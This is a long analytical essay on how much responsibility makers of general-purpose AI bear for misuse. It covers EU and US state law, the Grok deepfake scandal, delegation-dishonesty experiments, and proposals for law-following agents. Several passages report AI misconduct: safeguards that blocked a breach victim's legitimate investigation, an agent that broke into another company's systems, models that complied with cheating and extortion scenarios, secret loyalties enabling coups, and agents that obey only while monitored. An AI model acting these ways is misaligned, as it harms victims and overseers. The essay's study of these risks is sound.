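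Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. This is close to the opposite of the paint-maker's defense. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found below the standard such models require. A separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model was mainly meant to give the company time to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails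 in new essay*.

The only evidence for how well the classifiers work is Anthropic's word. But the pause shows that a company can hold back an extremely general product because of foreseeable misuse, without knowing who would misuse it. However, honest customers have to wait too, and a competitor may serve the dishonest ones in the meantime, since Amodei himself says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

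### The model can't see the context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that much of this effort is in the wrong place. The text of a fraudulent email can be the same as that of an honest one, and what makes it fraudulent may be a link that the sender adds after the model has written the text. A model that refused to write any email a fraudster could use would also refuse much ordinary business correspondence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the main defenses should be outside the model, for instance in the email system, which can examine the link.

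Other cases support them. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs nearly the same abilities to make sexual images of a consenting adult as it does to make them of someone who hasn't consented. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing its hacking abilities. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus model, but the model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the requests, and the company had to use an open-weight model instead. The safeguards couldn't distinguish the victim of an attack from an attacker, who might request the same kind of help.

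The objection about missing context is weaker against the company than against the model. A model given one email request lacks context, but the company may be able to see that the same account has requested four thousand emails, each to a different pensioner. Some requests also provide enough context on their own, such as one for a nude picture of a named classmate. Even if the email provider is better placed to catch a fraud, the AI company should still take easy precautions, because one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's. The objection does show that a maker shouldn't be blamed for every harm its model contributed to. When harmful and harmless requests look identical and the account shows nothing unusual, the company lacks the knowledge to do better, even if it has the power to refuse.

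### Responsibility brings power over customers

To get the missing context, a designer has to watch people. A chapter in Langvardt and Hurwitz's *Media and Society After Technological Disruption* (2024) warns that holding a business responsible for what its customers do gives it a reason to investigate and police them.

American courts have sometimes refused to impose such responsibility for this reason. In the early 1900s, officials demanded that telephone and telegraph companies cut off suspected bookmakers, and some judges said that supervising customers' morals was not the companies' job. In *Castaneda v. Olsher*, a tenant of a mobile-home park was injured in a gang shootout and argued that the landlord should not have rented to gang members. The Supreme Court of California rejected the claim, fearing that landlords would protect themselves by turning away families whose ethnicity, teenage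 children or style of dress might suggest a link to a gang.

The burden also tends to grow as precautions become cheaper. American law has long required employers to take reasonable care in hiring, but employers did not have to search criminal records nationwide when such searches were expensive. Once the searches became cheap, many employers effectively had to run them, and people with old convictions found it harder to get work. The worked example about safeguards has the same implication. If a maker must take any precaution that costs little for each harm it averts, cheaper surveillance will mean more surveillance, unless the loss of privacy also counts against the precaution.

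The loss of privacy clearly should count, and for chatbots it may be large, since people tell them things they would never tell a landlord. But some restrictions intrude on privacy much more than others. Filtering a model's training data requires no information about any customer, and a refusal in the middle of a conversation need not involve a record or a human reader. Monitoring accounts and asking people to prove who they are both involve watching people. A company that has reduced misuse through filtering and refusals has less reason to monitor accounts or check identities.

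AI companies exercise power when they decide what their models will refuse, because those refusals determine what millions of people can get help with. Competition limits this power somewhat, though only a few companies make the most capable models. Open-weight models limit it more, because a maker can't cut off someone who already has a copy. This is a serious argument for giving up control, so it would be odd to treat every decision to release a model's weights as negligence.

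### Giving up control on purpose

One of the leaders who lamented that he couldn't control the deepfake software had helped choose its license. His case differs from that of a drunk driver, whose inability to brake in time is no excuse, because there are often good reasons to publish code or a model but seldom a good reason to drive drunk. Kamachee and colleagues, who are concerned about misuse, accept that open-weight models support safety research and keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

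If a maker gives up control by choice, we have to judge that choice by what it knew at the time. Before release, it can still filter the training data, offer the model from its own servers first to see how people use it, and test whether users could easily retrain it for abuse. None of the ten video developers reported doing that test. A maker that took such steps and had a good reason for releasing the model can fairly say afterward that misuse is beyond its control. Skipping them removes that defense, because the lack of control then resulted from the maker's own carelessness.

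The leaders of the deepfake project are somewhere in between. They took their algorithm from an online forum that Reddit later banned for involuntary pornography, so the misuse was predictable. But a stricter license might not have achieved much, since it would have relied on anonymous strangers to obey it, so the decision that mattered was to publish the code at all.

Contributors who joined later had no part in that decision and couldn't reverse it without the consent of many earlier contributors, some of them anonymous. They have no control over the copies already in circulation, but they do control their own further work. A contributor who makes the faces more realistic or the program easier to use is deciding to release something new, and so is the student if she improves her voice-cloning program.

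## Do rules for general-purpose AI put more or less on its makers?

The European Union at first asked almost nothing of the makers of general-purpose AI, but later gave them their own duties. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by intended purpose. A system for ranking job applicants would be "high-risk", and its provider, the company that puts it on the market, would have to test it, document it and make sure people could oversee it. The proposal had no category for a system without a particular purpose.

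In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks among national governments, proposed an exemption in line with the weakening view. Selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the maker under the Act. A company that gave such a system a high-risk purpose would legally become its provider and take on the duties. OpenAI made a similar case the next year in a paper for EU officials that *Time* magazine later published. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

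Critics replied that the duties would fall on the companies least able to carry them out. A small company that builds a recruiting tool on someone else's model can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, made a similar argument in 2022. More than fifty researchers and organizations did the same in an April 2023 brief from the AI Now Institute, and also objected to letting developers avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

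In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, the governments adopted a text that applied some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but exempted any maker that had in good faith excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. In November 2023, a few weeks before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy still wanted to leave the makers of the largest models to codes of conduct, arguing that the law should regulate applications of AI and not the technology. The negotiators gave those makers binding duties instead.

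### What the AI Act requires

The Act's definition, which Wang and colleagues quote, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Generality here means having a wide range of purposes, but officials can't easily count purposes. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines instead use a rough test of whether the model took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

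The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the training content. These duties help other people take precautions, but none requires the maker to prevent misuse.

That kind of duty begins with models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes from the most capable models and can spread through the products built on them. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. According to the recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's edition of these rules, the Commission should consider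 factors such as how many businesses and people use the model, how autonomously it acts and which tools it can access.

So a model falls under this part of the Act because it is general, but how much its maker must do depends largely on the model's capability and reach. This fits the earlier worked example, in which most of the extra harm came from the billion users rather than the fifty harmful uses.

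The European Union's July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the definition and these duties unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They also kept part of the Slovenian idea. If a customer turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must still share documents, known limitations and technical access with the customer, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

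The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, by contrast, would put more responsibility on some makers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes a paragraph about providers who present a system as "broadly applicable" and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would treat such a system as intended for those uses too, and therefore as high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. It also seems unwilling to accept just a statement in the terms of service that such uses are excluded. A company that advertised its chatbot as good for everything would take on duties because of that breadth, which is close to the strengthening view.

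The same body of law thus puts less responsibility on a maker when a customer supplies the dangerous purpose, and more when the maker invites every purpose. These rules are consistent if responsibility depends on what the maker could expect. We don't yet know how much they change makers' behavior. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026.

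### California's dispute about motors

California had a similar debate in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The duty of care would have extended to copies altered by other people, unless those people had spent more than $10 million on further training.

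The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected that lawmakers should regulate applications, not technology. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law made manufacturers liable whenever somebody used a motor to do harm, they would either close down or make motors too small to be of much use.

Supporters of the bill included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Elon Musk, who runs an AI company. They argued that for some harms, a rule about applications comes too late. If somebody uses a model to start an epidemic, prosecuting him afterward does not undo the deaths. Only the developer can test the model before others can use it and decide not to release it.

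Ng's example describes a harsher law than the one Wiener proposed. The law in his example makes manufacturers liable for every harmful use, however careful they are, whereas SB 1047 required reasonable care. A motor is also more like a touch-screen driver than a chatbot, since it contributes the same turning force to a blender and a bomb. Still, nobody had worked out what reasonable care for a general-purpose model involved, and a nervous company might have treated the bill as if it punished every bad outcome. The supporters' argument works for catastrophes that nobody can undo, but much less well for harms such as a forged reference letter.

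Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Three states have since passed laws that still place the duties on developers:

- *California.* SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
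- *New York.* The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.
- *Illinois.* SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July 2026, is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as a first among the states.

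California dropped the general duty of reasonable care that had alarmed critics of SB 1047. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its precautions and follow them, but it largely chooses them itself. This makes neglect easier to see, because a company that does little has to publish a plan that shows it. The law requires less than Hinton and Bengio wanted, but more than Ng's principle would allow, because it applies before anyone has put the model to a particular use.

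### Is a model the wrong thing to regulate?

Wang and colleagues give a more careful version of Ng's objection. AI systems built for one task mostly help people make decisions, such as whom to hire or which tenant to accept. These systems raise similar worries about unfairness and unexplained decisions, so one set of rules can cover most of them. A general-purpose model can help with hiring too, but it can also write children's stories, contracts and computer code. The stories may be unsuitable for children, the contracts may contain invented facts, and the code may have security holes. The rules a legislature would want for all these uses therefore have no single aim in common.

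The uses share a model, so a regulator who targets the model has little to work with except technical properties, such as its size or the computation used to train it. These are easy to measure but poor indicators of harm. Wang and colleagues argue that such rules are broad in scope but shallow in substance.

General-purpose models are also harder to test. An evaluator can check a loan-scoring model against old loans, because the bank knows who repaid. The task determines what to measure and which inputs to try, and a colleague can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators use collections of questions that often don't resemble what people do with it.

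Wang and colleagues recommend that lawmakers regulate uses and their effects, rely on technical proxies sparingly, and look for constraints along the whole chain that leads to a harm. They also found laws that mix up the two kinds of AI. For example, a New Mexico bill defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, but required developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a loan-scoring model but makes little sense for a chatbot.

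The criticism of computing thresholds is persuasive if a threshold is meant to measure danger. In the EU, though, it mainly determines which companies have to investigate their own models, and a crude measure is more acceptable for that purpose. A tax office can likewise audit every large company without assuming that large companies cheat. The threshold will also become outdated as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so the AI Act lets the Commission change it.

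Regulating uses works best for lawful uses that people carry out badly. A bank will follow rules about scoring loans because it could lose its license. Someone who uses a chatbot to defraud people is already breaking the law, and another rule against that use would do little to deter him. Regulating only uses therefore leaves misuse almost entirely to the police.

The argument is also about what a legislature can usefully write into law. A company may owe precautions that no statute could specify in advance, because it knows its own product and can see much of what its customers do with it, and Wang and colleagues don't suggest otherwise.

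### Grok and the pen

The sexualized images that people made with Grok at the end of 2025 appeared in public because Musk's company xAI had built Grok into the social network X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that some of the images showed children in sexualized positions and that at least 23,000 were child abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample of Grok's images.

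On January 3, 2026, one of Musk's admirers wrote on X that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen for what somebody writes with it. Musk answered that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety team repeated the warning the next day. Later that month, Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that users who manipulated its instructions might occasionally get unexpected results.

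These are two of the designer's usual excuses, that the user chose to do it and that the designer didn't know. The first is true but incomplete. The people who typed those requests were to blame, and it was right to suspend their accounts or report them to the police. But a pen doesn't help someone who can't draw, whereas a person who asked Grok for a picture of a classmate supplied only a photograph and a sentence, and Grok made the picture. The comparison with uploading also overlooks Grok's part in making the picture, because a person who uploads an image has already made it or found it elsewhere.

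Ignorance is a weaker excuse for xAI. Open-weight image generators had been producing sexual pictures of real people for three years, and other companies were already filtering such requests. Even if nobody at xAI had foreseen this misuse before launch, the company knew about it once newspapers around the world were reporting it.

On January 9 X let only paying subscribers generate images in public replies. The British prime minister's office said this insulted victims by turning the creation of unlawful pictures into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI two days later. X then said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in bikinis and similar clothing, for all users,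 including paying subscribers. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks still got some sexualized pictures.

On January 26 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the Commission wanted to know whether X had done so before releasing Grok's new features. Vergnolle argues that these existing duties should have helped prevent the scandal, and treats the investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce them.

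All of these regulators could accept Musk's point that the users were to blame. The Commission was asking about the company's precautions. The strongest point against the company is that it found a restriction soon after governments insisted, and it could have tried the same one in December.

### A ban that covers more than apps

The EU also amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A Belgian minister had backed the change, which people called the "Grok amendment" (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

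A ban on "nudification" apps sounds like a rule tied to a purpose, like the Mishnah's rule about plows. Such a rule would cover an app that only makes fake nude images of people, but not Grok, which also answers questions about history and corrects spelling. If the legislators had stopped there, the maker of a general-purpose AI could have escaped the ban by pointing to the AI's other uses.

The European Union's amended text bars companies from marketing a system intended to make such images. It also adds a second test, which bars a system for which they are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if users can get them without significant technical changes and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The company has to allow for foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways around its safeguards, and correct misuse that people report. It has to foresee the type of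 misuse, but need not know who will undress whom.

Under the recitals, the duty varies with how much control the company has over its system. They list possible measures, from cleaning the training data to filtering the output, and the company only has to take those that are reasonable for its system. A company that runs the model through its own website may be expected to follow up reports of misuse. If anyone can download the model, regulators should take that into account. If somebody has to retrain the model to get such pictures from it, the maker has a good argument that the retraining was a significant technical change.

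In April, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch (2026) worried that the rule would go too far, especially for open-source developers. It argued that developers should not be liable when third parties misuse their systems or trick the systems into ignoring restrictions, as long as the developers take appropriate measures and the systems don't explicitly facilitate such images. The final text gives careful makers much of that protection, but a maker may still be liable when someone gets past its restrictions with a simple trick, because some tricks are foreseeable.

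The amendment also forbids "deployers" to use a system for this purpose, but in the AI Act that word doesn't cover people acting in a purely private capacity. A boy who uses his phone to make a fake nude image of a classmate is therefore outside the ban, though he may well be committing a crime under other laws. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that Michael McNamara, who helped to lead the European Parliament's work on the rule, described it as stopping the images "at source". Wiener's supporters had made the same argument about epidemics, which do far more harm in each case but are much rarer.

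Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times reports that in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper enforcement framework. The European Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps off their services, which extends the demand for precautions to companies that made neither the model nor the app.

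### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries to answer questions about responsibility. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, before the trouble with Grok, and 214 people completed all of them.

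The study covered 24 risks, from fraud to AI-assisted weapons. Most questions went only to people with relevant expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they rated how responsible seven kinds of people and organizations were for addressing it, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Scores for members of the public affected by AI were mostly 2 to 3. Saeri and colleagues describe users' scores as moderate at most in one place, but elsewhere say that users and deployers, the organizations that put AI systems to work, both scored moderate to high for many risks. They identify general-purpose developers, not specialized ones, as having the highest responsibility. But one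 participant rated both kinds of developer "primarily responsible" because both decide on a model's design and default settings.

The ratings of general-purpose developers reached consensus for most risks, particularly those involving malicious use or the safety of the system itself. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90 percent of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent were exactly on it.

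The comparison doesn't isolate generality, so it supports the strengthening view less than it appears to. Companies that make general-purpose models also tend to be richer than specialized developers, have more users and control more of what happens to their product, and the participants may have been responding to any of these differences. Saeri and colleagues do give one reason that concerns breadth. A single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard in the model might reduce many harms at once. In the worked example, that lowered the cost of averting a harm from $20,000 to $400. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the participants which safeguards work, so the study doesn't show which figure is nearer the truth.

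The participants were also not a random sample. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, referrals and a public sign-up form. People who volunteer for a survey about AI's risks may worry about those risks more than their colleagues do. Nearly four in five participants came from Europe or North America.

### Why the moral question stays open

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, but asked for a single score. A participant who gave a developer a 5 may have meant that the developer ought to deal with the risk, that nobody else could, or that its products were the cause. One of these can be true without the others. A locksmith, for example, can stop a burglary but has no duty to guard other people's doors at night. The question was also about addressing future risks, so even unanimous scores would not have shown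 who was to blame for a particular picture or fraud.

A better questionnaire would not settle it either. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements about who is vulnerable, which are largely factual, from disagreements about who is responsible, which they call largely normative. An AI researcher knows more than most people about what a filter can catch, but has no special authority on how to weigh a widow's savings against another customer's privacy.

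Laws are limited in a different way, because legislators have to choose tests that officials can apply. New York's threshold of $500 million in revenue spares small companies a burden and gives everyone a clear line, but a developer that earns $499 million has the same reasons to be careful. Laws can also come late. The ban on intimate images came into force almost a year after Grok began making them in large numbers, but the lack of a rule in December 2025 did not make xAI's conduct any better. A maker can do wrong in a trade that the ruler has not yet acted on, just as Aquinas thought that a craftsman could be innocent in a trade that the ruler ought to remove.

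A law can still change what a maker is responsible for by changing the maker's circumstances. The EU published a list of safeguards against intimate images in July 2026, so no company selling an image generator there can now plausibly claim that it didn't know about the problem or any way to reduce it. An enforced law can also weaken the excuse that a refused customer would go to a competitor, because it can make competitors refuse too.

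## Is an AI that carries out instructions still like a tool?

The admirer who compared Grok to a pen assumed that a person commits the wrong and a thing only helps. That assumption gets harder to defend as AI systems do more of the work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes an AI agent as a system that pursues complex goals by planning, adapting and taking actions directly. An obedient agent reliably follows the instructions of whoever has the right to direct it, whatever their purpose.

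When an AI follows instructions too literally, the problem is closer to a malfunction than to misuse. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) warns about agents that pursue badly specified goals in ways nobody wanted, such as one that raises a company's profits by eliminating regulatory oversight.

### A knife, a hired helper and an AI agent

Suppose a restaurant owner wants to ruin a rival. He can slash the tires of her delivery van with a knife, but the knife provides only a sharp edge. He still has to make the plan, find the nerve and wait for an hour in the dark. If he hires a helper instead, he can say "put her out of business" and go home. The helper provides the labor, the skill and much of the plan, but he may also refuse or go to the police.

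An obedient AI agent given the same instruction could post two hundred bad reviews from invented customers, send the health inspector a false complaint with forged photographs, and cancel the rival's fish order in her name.

| | Knife | Hired helper | Obedient AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | None | Whatever he happens to have | Expert at many computer tasks |
| Labor | None | One person's working hours | As many copies as the user can pay for |
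| Planning | None | Some | Most or all of it |
| Might refuse | No | Yes | No |
| Might go to the police | No | Yes | No |
| Risks prison | No | Yes | No |

The agent's lack of a conscience matters, even though nobody faults knife makers because knives lack one, since the agent does work that the restaurant owner would otherwise have had to give to a person.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to whoever directs them and treat the law only as a source of risk. Such an agent would often obey the law, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but would break it whenever that served its user. It could be a better accomplice than a person because it has no selfish reason to testify against its user for a lighter sentence, the user may be able to erase its memory, and it lacks the impulsiveness that often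 gets criminals caught.

In one invented case, set in 2028, criminals tell an agent to watch a chat group for people who have just made a lot of money in cryptocurrency, and to extort them. The agent picks a 16-year-old boy whose $1,000 is now worth over $100,000. It works out who he is from an old email address, makes fake pornography of him, and threatens to send it to his family and classmates unless he hands over 90 percent of his holdings. The criminals chose the kind of crime and victim, and the agent did everything else.

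### What is left of the toolmaker's excuses?

The restaurant owner is as guilty as if he had hired a person, so the maker can still truthfully say that the user chose to do wrong. But that defense was most persuasive when the user also had to supply the plan. Someone directing an agent only has to supply a goal, which may be innocent. If the owner had asked the agent to win back his customers and it had posted false reviews, nobody would have decided to do that. Hart and Honoré's principle about free choices would then give the maker no protection.

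The maker of an AI agent still doesn't know which customers will misuse it. But a customer who wants the agent to do something wrong has to tell it what to do, as he would a human helper, so the product receives that information even if nobody at the company does. Unlike a knife maker, the agent's maker can therefore decide in advance how the product will respond to such an instruction, including whether it will comply.

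A designer's excuse that the product was meant for something else was already weak for chatbots, and it is weaker for agents, because the plan for using an agent is roughly to hand it a task and wait.

The claim that nobody can remove the bad uses without losing the good ones is also less convincing for an AI that carries out instructions. Nobody can make a knife that cuts bread but not people, but a helper can refuse some requests and still be useful, just as an accountant can refuse to forge invoices. The claim still has some force when the agent lacks context. An agent asked to cancel a fish order, for example, can't always tell whose order it is.

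### Do people cheat more when a machine does it for them?

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested what people ask of an AI and what they get. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number they reported. An honest participant would make 35 cents, and one who reported a six every time would make 60.

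The first study randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. In one group, people reported the die rolls themselves, and 95 percent of them were honest. The other groups had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. When people had to write an explicit rule for each number ("if the die shows 2, report 2"), about 75 percent asked for honest reports. When they trained the program by choosing one of three sets of examples, about 50 percent did. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent did. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar.

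Köbis and colleagues think the dial and the examples make cheating easier because a person can get a lie told without spelling it out. The dial's design may exaggerate the effect, though. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been "honest" 14 percent of the time, which is close to the 15 percent figure. The effect is probably real, because the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

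In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a chatbot, and another 975 people acted as the human agents. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions were requests for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they requested it more of machines than of people. But when the instructions were to report a six every time, the machines complied in about 95 percent of cases and the human agents in about 40 percent. About half of the human agents reported honestly, although they could earn up to 50 cents by doing what the writer wanted.

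The fourth study was about tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, 35 percent of which would go to the Red Cross. After exclusions, there were 695 writers and 869 human agents. The table, from a preprint by Köbis and colleagues, shows what happened when a writer wanted the agent to declare nothing.

| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
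|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

The machines declared the full income as often as the people did, but many people compromised by hiding only some of it, which the machines rarely did. So the human agents in this study mainly reduced the size of the fraud, rather than refusing to commit it more often than the machines did.

The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A flat ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. In the die-roll task, the three newer models mostly kept cheating under the other five versions of the warning. A company could add such a ban automatically, but only for kinds of cheating it had already thought of.

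These results don't show how often current agents would comply, because the four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) date from 2023 and 2024. The sums were also tiny, and someone who gives up 50 cents to stay honest might not give up a salary to do so.

Delegating to a machine can make people more cooperative. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos and colleagues found this effect in a game where a group has to avert a shared loss. But they also cite an older experiment on sharing money in which people who delegated to other people tended to choose the agents who would give away the least. Köbis and colleagues found that people who could see agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. If customers for AI agents have similar preferences, a company that sells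 an honest agent may lose some business to one that sells a dishonest agent.

### Wrongs that need many people

The restaurant owner needs only one helper, but a president who wants to become a dictator needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, any of whom may refuse. Workers elsewhere can make a coup less rewarding by staying away from work. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this dependence on a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce a significant safeguard against tyranny, and argue that obedient AI agents would weaken it.

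Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. They describe three ways advanced AI could help one person or a small group seize power. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Someone who helps build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a small group could keep for itself the AI that is best at planning, hacking and designing weapons. They think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the head of an AI company could lead one, as could a head of state.

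Replacing human officials with AI could greatly weaken a check on illegal orders, even if the AI is no more obedient than they are. As an invented example, suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 officials, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the rest. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Now suppose 20 copies of one AI model replace them. The model also has a 10 percent chance of refusing, but its copies all respond in the same way. The chance that the order goes through rises to 90 percent, because there is only one decision instead of 20.

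Real officials are less independent than this. They watch what their colleagues do, and a leader can dismiss those who refuse and promote those who comply. Many past atrocities had no shortage of willing participants. But finding replacements takes time, and someone who has lost a job for refusing may talk to a newspaper.

Officials also have reasons other than conscience to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the prospect of a lawsuit might have made the warden hesitate. If an AI agent running the prison did the same and the state were immune from lawsuits, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. An agent also can't go to prison, so unless its designers give it some other reason to obey the law, it has only its superiors'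 interests to consider.

People sometimes refuse good orders. After the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, many officials in the South refused to integrate them. Obedient agents would have integrated the schools sooner, if the person directing them had wanted that. So the argument from lost refusals works only if people refuse terrible orders more often than good ones. This is plausible for orders to shoot a crowd, but less obvious for ordinary policy.

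### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They care most about central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and about agents that exercise government power. They don't insist that agents obey every law, such as the rules on jaywalking. Under their proposal, a government would have to show that an agent follows the law before letting it exercise government power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and they want the systems audited for secret loyalties.

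Developers could instead train agents to act on good values, but they would then have to choose those values. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which drew German soldiers of 1943 as people of several races because Google had tried to make its pictures more diverse. Many critics concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. Laws at least come from elected legislatures, and courts can settle disputes about what the laws mean.

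The main difficulty is that laws can be wicked. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) asks whether an AI system should follow laws that support slavery, genocide or racial discrimination. It leaves the question open, but warns that a system choosing which laws to follow could undermine their equal application and, in time, the rule of law. Current models may already defer to rules too much. According to *Blind Refusal* (2026), language models refuse to help users evade rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate.

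Suppose the law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose had existed in a country with a law for returning escaped slaves. An agent would have helped an owner track down a runaway, since this was legal, and refused to help a neighbor hide her. Some of the people whose refusals we most admire were breaking the law. A dictator who controls the legislature could also legalize what he wants done before ordering it. Law-following agents would therefore restore the human check against illegal orders, but not against legal ones.

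A designer could partly fix this by letting agents refuse tasks that are legal but atrocious, while never letting them break the law. The slave owner would then have to do his own tracking, but the neighbor would still get no help. O'Keefe and colleagues leave room for such a design, because they don't claim that the law should be the only constraint on agents beyond loyalty. They also accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

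When a law is disputed, an agent might try to predict what a court would decide, but many questions about what a president may do never reach a court. The agent would also have to leave some true facts out of its prediction, such as that a particular judge takes bribes. If agents do follow the courts, a single judge's ruling might change the behavior of every agent in the country overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. They don't settle what should happen when the president, who has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, interprets it in his own favor.

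It is also unclear whether anyone could verify that an agent follows the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent might comply only while somebody is monitoring it. If so, passing a test before deployment would not prove much.

### The case for obedience

An obedient agent at least makes it clear who did what. If the restaurant owner types out his plan and the agent carries it out exactly, he is plainly the author of the act, and the typed instructions may be enough to prove it in court. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. If the agent instead followed its own judgment, the owner could blame the agent, and its maker could blame the owner.

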